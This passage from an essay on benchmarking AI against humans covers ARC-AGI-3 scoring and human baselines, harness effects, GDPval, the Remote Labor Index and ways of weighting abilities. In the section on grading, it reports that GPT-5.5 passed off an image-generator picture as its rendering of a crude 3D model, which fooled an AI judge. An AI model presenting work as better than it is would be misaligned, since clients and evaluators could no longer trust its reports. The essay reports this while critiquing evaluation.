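Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can explain why the model fails. If a question needs level 4 reasoning and the model's reasoning ability is 2, the model will probably fail, however much it knows. The ratings also showed that some tests do not measure what their names suggest. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable ability on most of the other scales.

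Zhou and colleagues used the ratings, along with how easy each question is to guess, to predict which questions each model would get right. They compared this method with fine-tuning a language model on the text of the questions and with using numerical summaries of the questions' words. The table gives the chance that a method rates a question the model got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

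| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on ratings was no more accurate than the fine-tuned model. But once the questions had been rated, it took four seconds to train on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. It was more accurate on unfamiliar tasks, where a general scale ought to help.

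The predictions were weakest for strong models on new benchmarks, where they would now be most useful. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the figure fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. The researchers partly blame a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly. Much stronger models have appeared since. Because the scales have no upper limit but any set of questions does, the researchers propose adding levels up to 10 and harder questions to match.

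All 15 test-takers were language models, so the study shows how people and machines could be measured on the same scale, but not where people would fall on it. It also covers only text, leaving out robots and most kinds of navigation.

### Where human judgement returns

Legg and Hutter's formula includes every environment that a computer could simulate, so nobody has to choose which ones to include. But people must still choose the programming language that determines each environment's weight. Programmers design languages to make common tasks easy to write, so even an ordinary language reflects human purposes to some extent. A practical test requires further choices, such as how many environments to sample and how complex they can be.

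The demand scales depend more on humans. Zhou and colleagues adapted them from a list of abilities based on research into human psychology, animal cognition and AI. They wanted categories that people would understand, and left out some that are less informative about machines than about humans, such as processing speed. The scale for a question's length is based on how long a fully competent person would need to answer it. Another scale covers the everyday knowledge that most people in a society pick up.

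But choosing what to measure is different from setting the standard. If everyone became better at arithmetic, a level 3 arithmetic question would still be level 3, but every machine's percentile among humans would fall. The researchers also say that humans are "not the gold standard" for the levels. They treat successful prediction as separate support for the scale, and a scale that reflected only human prejudice would be unlikely to predict a machine's results on new tasks.

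That support has so far come from language models answering questions that mostly resemble human exams. A machine with a very different design might have an important ability that no scale covers, because people lack it and have never needed to name it. If the machine's failures on new tasks were much harder to predict than those of language models, that would suggest the list of demands was incomplete.

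Rewards raise a different problem. Legg and Hutter avoid favouring human goals by counting every computable pattern of reward, so an environment that rewards an agent for pressing the left button can count for more than one that rewards it for curing a disease. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know whether a machine would be useful. Giving more weight to the environments people care about would address this, but it would mean measuring intelligence by human goals, even without comparing the machine with a human.

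## When has a machine exceeded humans at a task?

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal that requires a system to exceed humans, so researchers need a way to tell when it has. In chess this is easy, because a machine can play the world champion. Most tasks have no champion, so researchers compare the machine with whichever people they managed to test. The result can depend on who those people were, how much they were paid, how long they had, and which statistic the researchers used to combine their results into a single human score.

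ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of how much these choices matter because its makers published detailed records of how people did, and a machine scored above the human baseline in September 2026.

### The games and the players

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can take a few actions, such as pressing a key or clicking a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. The test follows Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficient learning, and measures how many actions a player needs to finish a level they have never seen.

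The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested people in person in San Francisco. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), reports 486, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They were members of the public of various ages and occupations, and the foundation did not seek out people who were good at puzzles. Participants received about $130 for attending a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, and staff asked them to stop after about 20 minutes.

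The foundation left out sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. It also counted a session as an attempt only if the player took more than 30 actions, so people who gave up almost immediately were not counted as failures.

About ten people tried each game proposed for ARC-AGI-3. If fewer than two of them finished every level, the developers revised the game or the foundation dropped it. The test therefore cannot reveal a kind of puzzle that people fail, because games of that kind would have been revised or dropped. ARC-AGI-3 can show whether machines have caught up with people on puzzles that people can solve, but it is not evidence that human intelligence is general.

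### How 42% and 100% can both be true

ARC Prize describes the test as "100% solvable by humans". It also published the results for the 25 games that anyone can play online. Together they show 145 solves in 342 plays, or 42%. These are some of the games:

| Game | Plays | Solves | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| sc25 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
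| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

Far more people played lp85 than any other game, and most of them failed. Giving every game equal weight raises the average to 45%.

At least two people finished each game, so 100% of the games count as solvable, including bp35, which 12 of 14 people failed to finish. Only 42% of attempts succeeded, and in 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half did.

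The 100% figure supports the claim that people can solve every game, so a machine's failure cannot be explained by a game being impossible. It does not show that a typical person could solve a given game, or that any one person could solve them all, since different people may have solved different games. The threshold of two solvers out of ten is also low. A game that each person has only a 20% chance of solving would still pass 62% of the time.

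The 42% is a better guide to what an ordinary person does on a first attempt, though it doesn't show how close some people came. Only two players finished all nine levels of bp35, but at least eight others finished six or more. The figure is probably too high for the test as a whole, because the foundation deliberately made the public games easier than the 110 it keeps private.

The previous test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, raised the same issue. The foundation had checked that people could solve all of its puzzles. If that sets the human score at 100%, a machine could at most match it. But the LessWrong post *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated* calculated that about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, so the average person scored 53% at most. The post concluded that GPT-5.2 and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro had already surpassed people by that standard.

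### What a score of 100% means

ARC-AGI-3 scores a machine by comparing the number of actions it takes with a human baseline. On each level, the foundation divides the baseline by the machine's number and squares the result. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count more than earlier ones.

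A machine could score 60% by finishing every level with about 29% more actions than the baseline, or by playing very efficiently but failing to finish many games, so that score doesn't mean it solved 60% of the games.

At first, the baseline on each level was the number of actions the second-best player took. In April 2026 the foundation replaced this with the median among players who finished the level, partly because a lucky player could set a baseline that good reasoning alone could not match. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was better, and a wrong guess made the lowest number of actions unreachable.

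Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 40, 50 and 80 actions. The old baseline would be 24 actions and the new one would be 40. A machine that took 40 actions would score 36% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who did very well on most levels could make up for one poor level. ARC Prize reported that the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. Leading AI systems were scoring below 1% at the time, so the changes could add little to their scores. The choice of baseline matters much more for a machine that plays about as efficiently as people.

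The new baseline is closer to ordinary play, but it is the median of only the people who finished. People who get stuck are excluded, so stronger players set the baseline on the later levels. Only two people finished the last level of bp35. With two finishers, the foundation's rule picks the slower one, who is also the second-best player, so the baseline there did not change.

The "human" score of 100% represents a hypothetical player who finishes every level at the median pace. The average participant would score well below that. Ten people played the public game ka59, and the foundation reports that three finished all seven levels, one finished six, one finished five, two finished one and three finished none. Even if all ten had played with perfect efficiency until they stopped, their average score would have been at most 44%. The same calculation gives a maximum average of 67% across the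 five public games that had exactly ten players.

The LessWrong user momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its statistics to get a striking result. The criticism is partly fair, because a reader could easily take the 100% for an average. But the scoring doesn't explain the whole gap. People finished 42% of the public games on their first attempt, and the AI systems of March 2026 would not have come close to that on the private games under any scoring rule.

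momom2 also objected that the score cannot measure superhuman performance. That is true of the total, which stops at 100%. The foundation can still show how far a machine is ahead by publishing the number of actions it took.

### Astra's results

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI system on its leaderboard, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

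In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 private games, using two versions of the software that connects a model to the game. Engineers call this software a harness. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model using it remembers only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI's own harness also saves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long records so that they still fit in its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of how much the model reasons:

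| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's harness | Cost, standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, OpenAI's harness (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
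| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With OpenAI's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. These figures come from the run that scored 98.6%, not the one that scored 99.9%.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the two models used different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement in a few months, but it is below the human baseline.

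Astra might do at least as well as the average person. Results from the public games suggest that an average participant would score well under 67%, and the private games are harder. Showing that people beat Astra in the standard setup would require comparing it with everyone who tried the private games, including those who failed.

Newer models have improved further, and their scores still depend heavily on the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

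ARC Prize wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while real problems are often open-ended. Earlier in the year, the foundation had cited the gap between people and machines on this test as evidence that AGI did not yet exist. The two positions are consistent, because learning these games as efficiently as people do could be necessary for AGI without being sufficient.

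### What counts as cost

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation calculates that it paid people $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they solved. Including their many failed attempts, this comes to about $35 per solved game at the success rate on the public games, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

The foundation also estimates the cost of powering the participants' brains at electricity prices. A brain uses about 20 watts, which comes to less than a tenth of a cent per game. This figure is not comparable with Astra's $342, which also covers chips, buildings, staff and possibly profit. A fair comparison would be between the electricity costs of both, or between the price of hiring a person and the price of using the model.

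The test's score counts only actions in the game, not money, so a machine can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. Counting actions makes sense when each trial is expensive or dangerous. A doctor who finds the right treatment after two attempts is better than one who needs ten, even if the first doctor spends longer thinking. An employer who pays by the hour might prefer a measure that includes time.

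The score also doesn't count what a player learned before the game began. Chollet's definition of intelligence does include earlier experience, and the foundation tries to make that experience irrelevant by designing games unlike any others, though this is hard to guarantee. During a test on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the test's number code for colours, though nobody had given it the code. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as a sign that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. The foundation therefore made the private games in the new test different from the public ones.

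### Performance and competence

It is unclear which of Astra's two scores reflects its real ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* explains competence as roughly what someone can do in favourable conditions, and performance as what they do when other factors interfere. A blindfolded person, for example, can't read a page but still knows how to read.

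The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* describes his argument that results may not reflect underlying competence, because researchers give people and machines the same task in different ways.

This seems to be what happened to Astra in the standard harness. Its hidden reasoning disappeared after every move, which is a little like making a person with amnesia play using a notebook. In OpenAI's harness it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", far more than it scored in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. Much of its trouble therefore came from losing track of its work rather than from failing to understand the games.

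OpenAI had noticed the same problem with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that saving the reasoning and condensing the records tripled Sol's score. With OpenAI's harness, Sol finished all six levels of cd82, a public game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

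The foundation has good reasons to keep the standard harness. It allows a fair comparison between companies, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. But the results with OpenAI's harness give a better comparison between Astra and people, since people also remember what they were just thinking.

People's results may understate their competence too. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes of the roughly 20 allowed, so many people probably gave up while they still had a chance, perhaps because an extra $5 wasn't worth the frustration. Participants also had no scratch pad, while Astra could keep written notes in both setups. Larger rewards, paper and a second attempt would probably have raised the 42%. Fatigue may also have lowered it, since people played about nine games in a session. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*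 notes that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without getting tired.

However, a company can appeal to competence to excuse almost any failure, by saying that its model would have passed with better software. To rule this out, researchers have to check that the software does not supply the solution.

A team at Duke University built a harness around a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The harness evidently contained strategies that suited some games and not others, so the 97.1% partly reflects the cleverness of the people who built it. Zeng and colleagues' harness reached about 99% on the public games without changing the models. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program and use it to plan, so its designers also supplied part of the method.

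OpenAI's harness helps a model remember its work but gives it no guidance on how to play. Astra also achieved its scores on private games. Both facts make the scores much better evidence of what the model itself can do.

### Earlier claims about language

Researchers had claimed superhuman results on language tests years before ARC-AGI-3. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), now mainly of historical interest, examined where the human scores on those tests came from. Its main example was SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of the tasks, and people ranked eighth on the leaderboard.

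On most of the tasks, people answered far fewer questions than the machines. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, researchers tested people on 100 questions, about 3% of the total. People scored 89% and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. With so few questions, chance alone could easily move the human score by six points in either direction, so the 3.4-point gap doesn't show that the machine was better.

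The tests also calculated human scores in different ways. One averaged individual scores, while most used a majority vote. If five people each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right about 94% of the time. A machine that scores 90% would then do better than each person but worse than their vote, so a researcher could truthfully report that it scored above or below humans.

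Pay for the people tested ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for some tasks the researchers did not report pay. The lowest rate was for a reading task on which machines beat people. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have contributed to the gap, though they did not test this by paying people more.

Some of the official answers were also wrong. For a question about what affects the motion of an object, the answer key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A machine trained on similar questions can learn the habits of the people who wrote the key, while a person who answers sensibly loses a point.

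Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no good evidence that the language models of 2023 were superhuman, or that people were better than the models. A badly measured human baseline can favour either machines or people. Most of the errors Declerck and colleagues found favoured machines, whereas the 100% baseline for ARC-AGI-3 makes ordinary people look better than they were.

### What a claim must specify

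Better reporting would easily fix some of these problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people they tested, what qualifications those people had and how they were recruited. It also asks developers to describe what resources the people had and how the human test differed from the machine's. Developers who tested nobody should explain why.

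Anyone who says that a machine has exceeded humans at a task should specify:

- which people they tested, how many there were, and how they chose and paid them
- how they chose the questions or games, whether they removed any because people failed, and whether both sides got the same ones
- what tools, memory, time, practice and number of attempts each side had
- whether the human score is an average, a median, a vote or the best result, whether it includes people who gave up, and how uncertain it is
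- what they counted as cost, such as actions, hours, money or energy, and whether they counted it in the same way for both sides.

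## Which tasks are important, and who decides?

Goldfeder and colleagues require SAI to learn tasks beyond human ability only if those tasks have utility. Without this condition, a machine would have to learn endless useless tasks. But they write that they have not yet "precisely defined utility", and they call the choice of definition "largely orthogonal" to their arguments, meaning that the arguments hold under any definition.

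This is true of some of their arguments. Deciding whether people are specialised animals doesn't require a list of important tasks, but deciding whether a particular machine has reached SAI does, because the choice of tasks can reverse the answer.

Suppose a system and a typical person take tests in mathematics, coding and physical care, such as helping someone out of bed.

| | System | Human |
|---|---|---|
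| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Coding | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Physical care | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Average with half the weight on care | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The system wins if all three tasks have equal weight and loses if care has half the weight. The result changes when care's weight passes three sevenths, or about 43%.

SAI requires a system to be able to exceed people at every human task that counts, rather than on average, so the choice of tasks matters even more. A system that is excellent at mathematics but cannot learn to provide physical care better than people fails if care is on the list, and may pass if it is not. Measuring adaptation speed also requires deciding how much each task matters, since somebody has to say whether learning mathematics in an hour makes up for needing ten years to learn care.

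The choice of tasks has already reversed a comparison between two AI systems. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored six points higher on the company's index, which combines many tests. But it scored about 45 Elo points lower on one of those tests, which measures professional work and is adapted from OpenAI's GDPval. On the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players, a 45-point gap means that judges are expected to prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time.

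### Economic value

One way to choose tasks is to look at what people are paid to do. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to perform "the tasks for which humans get paid". OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI by performance on "most economically valuable work".

Payment is good evidence that somebody wants a task done, and governments already collect statistics on wages. But a price reflects what a little more of something is worth to buyers, not how much everyone would lose without it. Farming makes up only about 1% of the US economy, yet nobody can live without food. Prices also depend on how much money buyers have, so a rich patient's cosmetic surgery can count for more than a poor patient's vaccine.

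The word "most" in OpenAI's definition is unclear too. It could mean most occupations, most hours of work or most of the money people earn. A machine that could do the work of a few highly paid professions might meet the definition by one of these measures but not by another.

### GDPval

OpenAI researchers designed *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to test AI on economically valuable work. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with each task weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to classify tasks as digital or not. Workers in the 44 selected occupations earn about $3 trillion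 a year in total.

Experienced professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quotation for a customer. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the machine's work with a human expert's. Nobody told them which was which, but the style sometimes made it clear, and the work from the model Grok occasionally included its name. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, yet two experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time.

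In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human expert on 47.6% of tasks. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 matched or beat the expert on 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

Artificial Analysis has tested newer models on its version of GDPval, the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 Elo points, on a scale that sets one DeepSeek model at 1600. These scores compare the models only with one another, so they don't show how often a model would beat a professional.

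GDPval uses economic value to decide which occupations to include, but not how much each one counts. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so recreation workers count as much as compliance officers. Weighting the results by total wages would reflect economic value more closely and could change which model ranks first.

The test also leaves out much of what people in these occupations do. It has no manual work, no tasks that require talking to other people, and none that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge or a company's own software. The instructions contain everything the worker needs to know, whereas a real employee often has to find out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context.

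### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI instead used projects that freelancers had already completed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes 240 projects, most of them collected from people who find work through the website Upwork. One client, for example, wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations of their features. The average project took a person about 29 hours and cost $633.

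Human judges look at the client's instructions, the freelancer's work and the machine's work, then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

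Part of the rise since 2025 probably comes from giving the agents more time, software and feedback. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had only an hour for each project and lacked much of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety later gave them up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work and ask for improvements. The original 2.5% may therefore have understated what AI could do at the time.

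The automation rate counts a cheap project as much as an expensive one. Half the projects cost $200 or less, so a machine that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most about a sixth of the money. Mazeika and colleagues also report the dollars earned, a measure closer to what Nilsson and OpenAI had in mind.

The Remote Labor Index covers only some kinds of remote work. Its projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 job categories. It excludes work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results. It also excludes projects that involve dealing with people, and work that judges could not easily inspect on a web page, such as the programming behind a website. The remaining projects are mostly ones that people can judge by looking or listening, such as design and video.

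### Two tests of the same thing

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both meant to measure economically valuable work, but they give very different impressions of AI. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared them with a third test, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| Test | Average time for a person | Best AI score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
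| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 4% |

The scores are not fully comparable. APEX-Agents checks the work against a list of required facts instead of comparing it with a person's, and its tasks were deliberately made hard for AI. But someone who had heard only that AI could do 74% of "economically valuable" tasks would have had a very different picture of its abilities from someone who had heard only the 4% figure.

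Which model ranks higher can also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 21.3% of Remote Labor Index projects, and Claude Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many. On Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, Fable 5.2 scored slightly lower than Opus 5.5, though the gap was within the margin of error.

Even a perfect score on these tests would not mean that a machine could replace the people who do the work. Brand and Burnham instead expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning them, giving them to AI and checking the results.

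### What pay leaves out

People do a lot of important work without pay, including cooking, raising children and looking after elderly relatives, and GDP mostly excludes it. If two neighbours stop looking after their own children and instead pay each other to do it, GDP goes up, although the children receive no more care than before.

Economists can estimate the value of unpaid work by asking what it would cost to hire someone to do it. This method would count unpaid care, but value it at the wages of paid carers, which are often low. Anyone who thinks the market undervalues care would still object to the result.

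GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also leave out physical work, because they test software on a computer. Builders, cleaners and nurses earn wages, so any measure of economic value should include their work. Leaving it out is reasonable for a test of digital work, but it means neither test can show whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

### What is easy to grade

A test needs results that judges can examine in a reasonable time and mostly agree on. A spreadsheet is much easier to grade than a teacher's influence on a child, which may not be clear for twenty years. Tests therefore include too many tasks like the spreadsheet.

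Testing machines on work that is easy to check probably makes them look better on the whole, because developers can also train them most easily on that work. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that models seemed to do less well in many occupations that involve building relationships slowly or working out what a client really wants. But the choice of tasks can also make machines look worse. The Remote Labor Index leaves out much of the programming behind websites, and coding is one of AI's strengths.

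Cheaper grading could make the problem worse. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its success rates for older models roughly matched those from human judges. It then tried the judge on two newer models. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

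In one architectural project, for example, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D model to notice. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it can help track progress, but it can't measure how much of the work a client would accept.

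### Prices change when machines do the work

The price of a task usually falls once a machine can do it. If importance depends on price, the task then becomes less important because the machine has succeeded.

Suppose a company needs a logo, which costs $200, and an animation, which costs $800. An AI system learns to make the logo for $20 but cannot make the animation. It can do 20% of the work by value at the old prices, but only about 2% at the new prices with the same abilities, because the logo is now $20 of an $820 total.

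Mazeika and colleagues call this kind of saving autoflation. To measure it, they price each project at the cost of the human's work, or of an AI's work if an AI completed the project for less, and calculate the percentage by which the total cost falls. In the example, it falls from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18%.

If people always measured value at current prices, AI could take over one task after another without ever doing "most economically valuable work". But AI's share could also rise if lower prices led people to buy more. If logos became so cheap that the company bought 50 at $20 each, it would spend $1,000 on logos and $800 on the animation, and the AI would be doing more than half of the work by value.

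Wages for the remaining human work also change. If AI makes programmers more productive and their pay rises, hospitals may have to pay nurses more to stop them leaving for better-paid jobs, even though the work of nursing hasn't changed. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If AI puts programmers out of work instead, some may look for jobs in care, which would push wages there down. In either case, the weight of care work would change because of what machines can do in programming.

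The simplest solution is to keep the prices from a particular year. The Remote Labor Index does something similar by using the prices freelancers originally charged. But these prices become less relevant over time. A list from 1930 would still include calculating tables of logarithms by hand. The testers can update the list every few years and publish results for both the old and new versions, so readers can see how much of a change comes from the machines and how much from the prices.

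### Equal weight for every mental ability

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on mental tests. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. They don't use prices, and they describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
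|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Unlike a list of paid tasks, this list doesn't change when wages do, and it shows where a system is weak. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so it could not reliably keep what it had learned from one occasion to the next. A test of short, separate tasks would probably miss this weakness.

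Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the psychologists divided up the mind. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, so memory makes up 30% of the score. If the researchers had treated memory as a single ability and weighted the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 65% instead of 57%.

The theory does not provide weights for the abilities either. It describes which mental skills tend to go together in people, not which matter most. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to encourage breadth, which is a reasonable aim but reflects their own judgement of what is important. General knowledge, for instance, has five equal parts, so knowing history counts as much as having common sense.

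They also leave out physical abilities such as movement and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not the body it controls. The system in the earlier example scored 0.2 on physical care, a weakness that would not show up in their test, in GDPval or in the Remote Labor Index.

### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

An ordinary average lets a high score in one ability offset a low score in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is wrong for general intelligence, because a system that cannot remember anything is not general, however good it is at mathematics. He wants a score that falls when abilities are uneven.

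He uses a family of averages that mathematicians call generalised means. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is:

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so mathematicians use the value it approaches there, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores.

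With equal weights, the system that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets these results:

| Value of p | Type of average | System | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary (arithmetic) | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0 | Geometric | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Towards minus infinity | Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The person scores 0.60 every time because all three of their scores are the same. The system wins only with the ordinary average, so penalizing uneven scores can reverse the result even if everyone agrees on the weights.

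Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which would give the system in the example a score of about 0.54. When he applied this method to the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, GPT-4's score fell from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's fell from 58% to 24%. The 58% is Fourati's figure for GPT-5's ordinary average, and the published total is 57%.

These figures depend on how he treats zeros. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so he replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks. With this adjustment, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. If he had used one thousandth instead, it would have been about 31%, and the final score would have risen from 24% to about 29%. No test could distinguish a memory score of one millionth from one of one thousandth, so the final score should not depend on the difference.

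The method also counts some improvements much more than others. Fourati imagines a model identical to GPT-5 except that its score for storing long-term memories rises from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average would rise by three points, while his measure would more than double. The larger increase may be right if poor memory was holding back everything else the model did, but the scores can't show whether it was.

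He supports his measure by comparing it with other tests. GPT-5's score of 24% on his measure is closer than its ordinary average of 58% to its results on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests do not measure the same thing. If ARC-AGI-2 had included more easy puzzles, the scores would have been higher, and the ordinary average might have looked like the better match.

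He also points out that, in people, a severe weakness in one mental ability can limit the others. This may not hold for machines, if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about strange intelligence. Even for people, psychologists let strengths partly offset weaknesses, since IQ tests usually add up scores from different parts.

Whether to penalise unevenness depends on how people will use the system. A penalty makes sense when one job needs several abilities together. A surgeon needs good eyesight, steady hands and medical knowledge in the same operation, so excellent knowledge cannot make up for shaking hands. But a company can use one system for its accounts and another for its advertising, so it doesn't matter if the accounting system draws badly.

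Goldfeder and colleagues should therefore be wary of a general penalty. They recommend specialised systems, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. A measure that marked down the protein system for folding laundry badly would discourage that specialisation. For a single job, minimum scores may be clearer than either kind of average; a driving examiner, for example, will fail someone who ignores red lights, however well they park.

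### Agreement and individual goals

Societal agreement, the other standard that Goldfeder and colleagues mention, could include unpaid work and give poor people the same say as rich ones. Researchers could ask a representative sample of the public how important different tasks are.

Voting may not produce a consistent order, however. Suppose three equally large groups rank medicine, housing and art:

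- Group A prefers medicine, then housing, then art.
- Group B prefers housing, then art, then medicine.
- Group C prefers art, then medicine, then housing.

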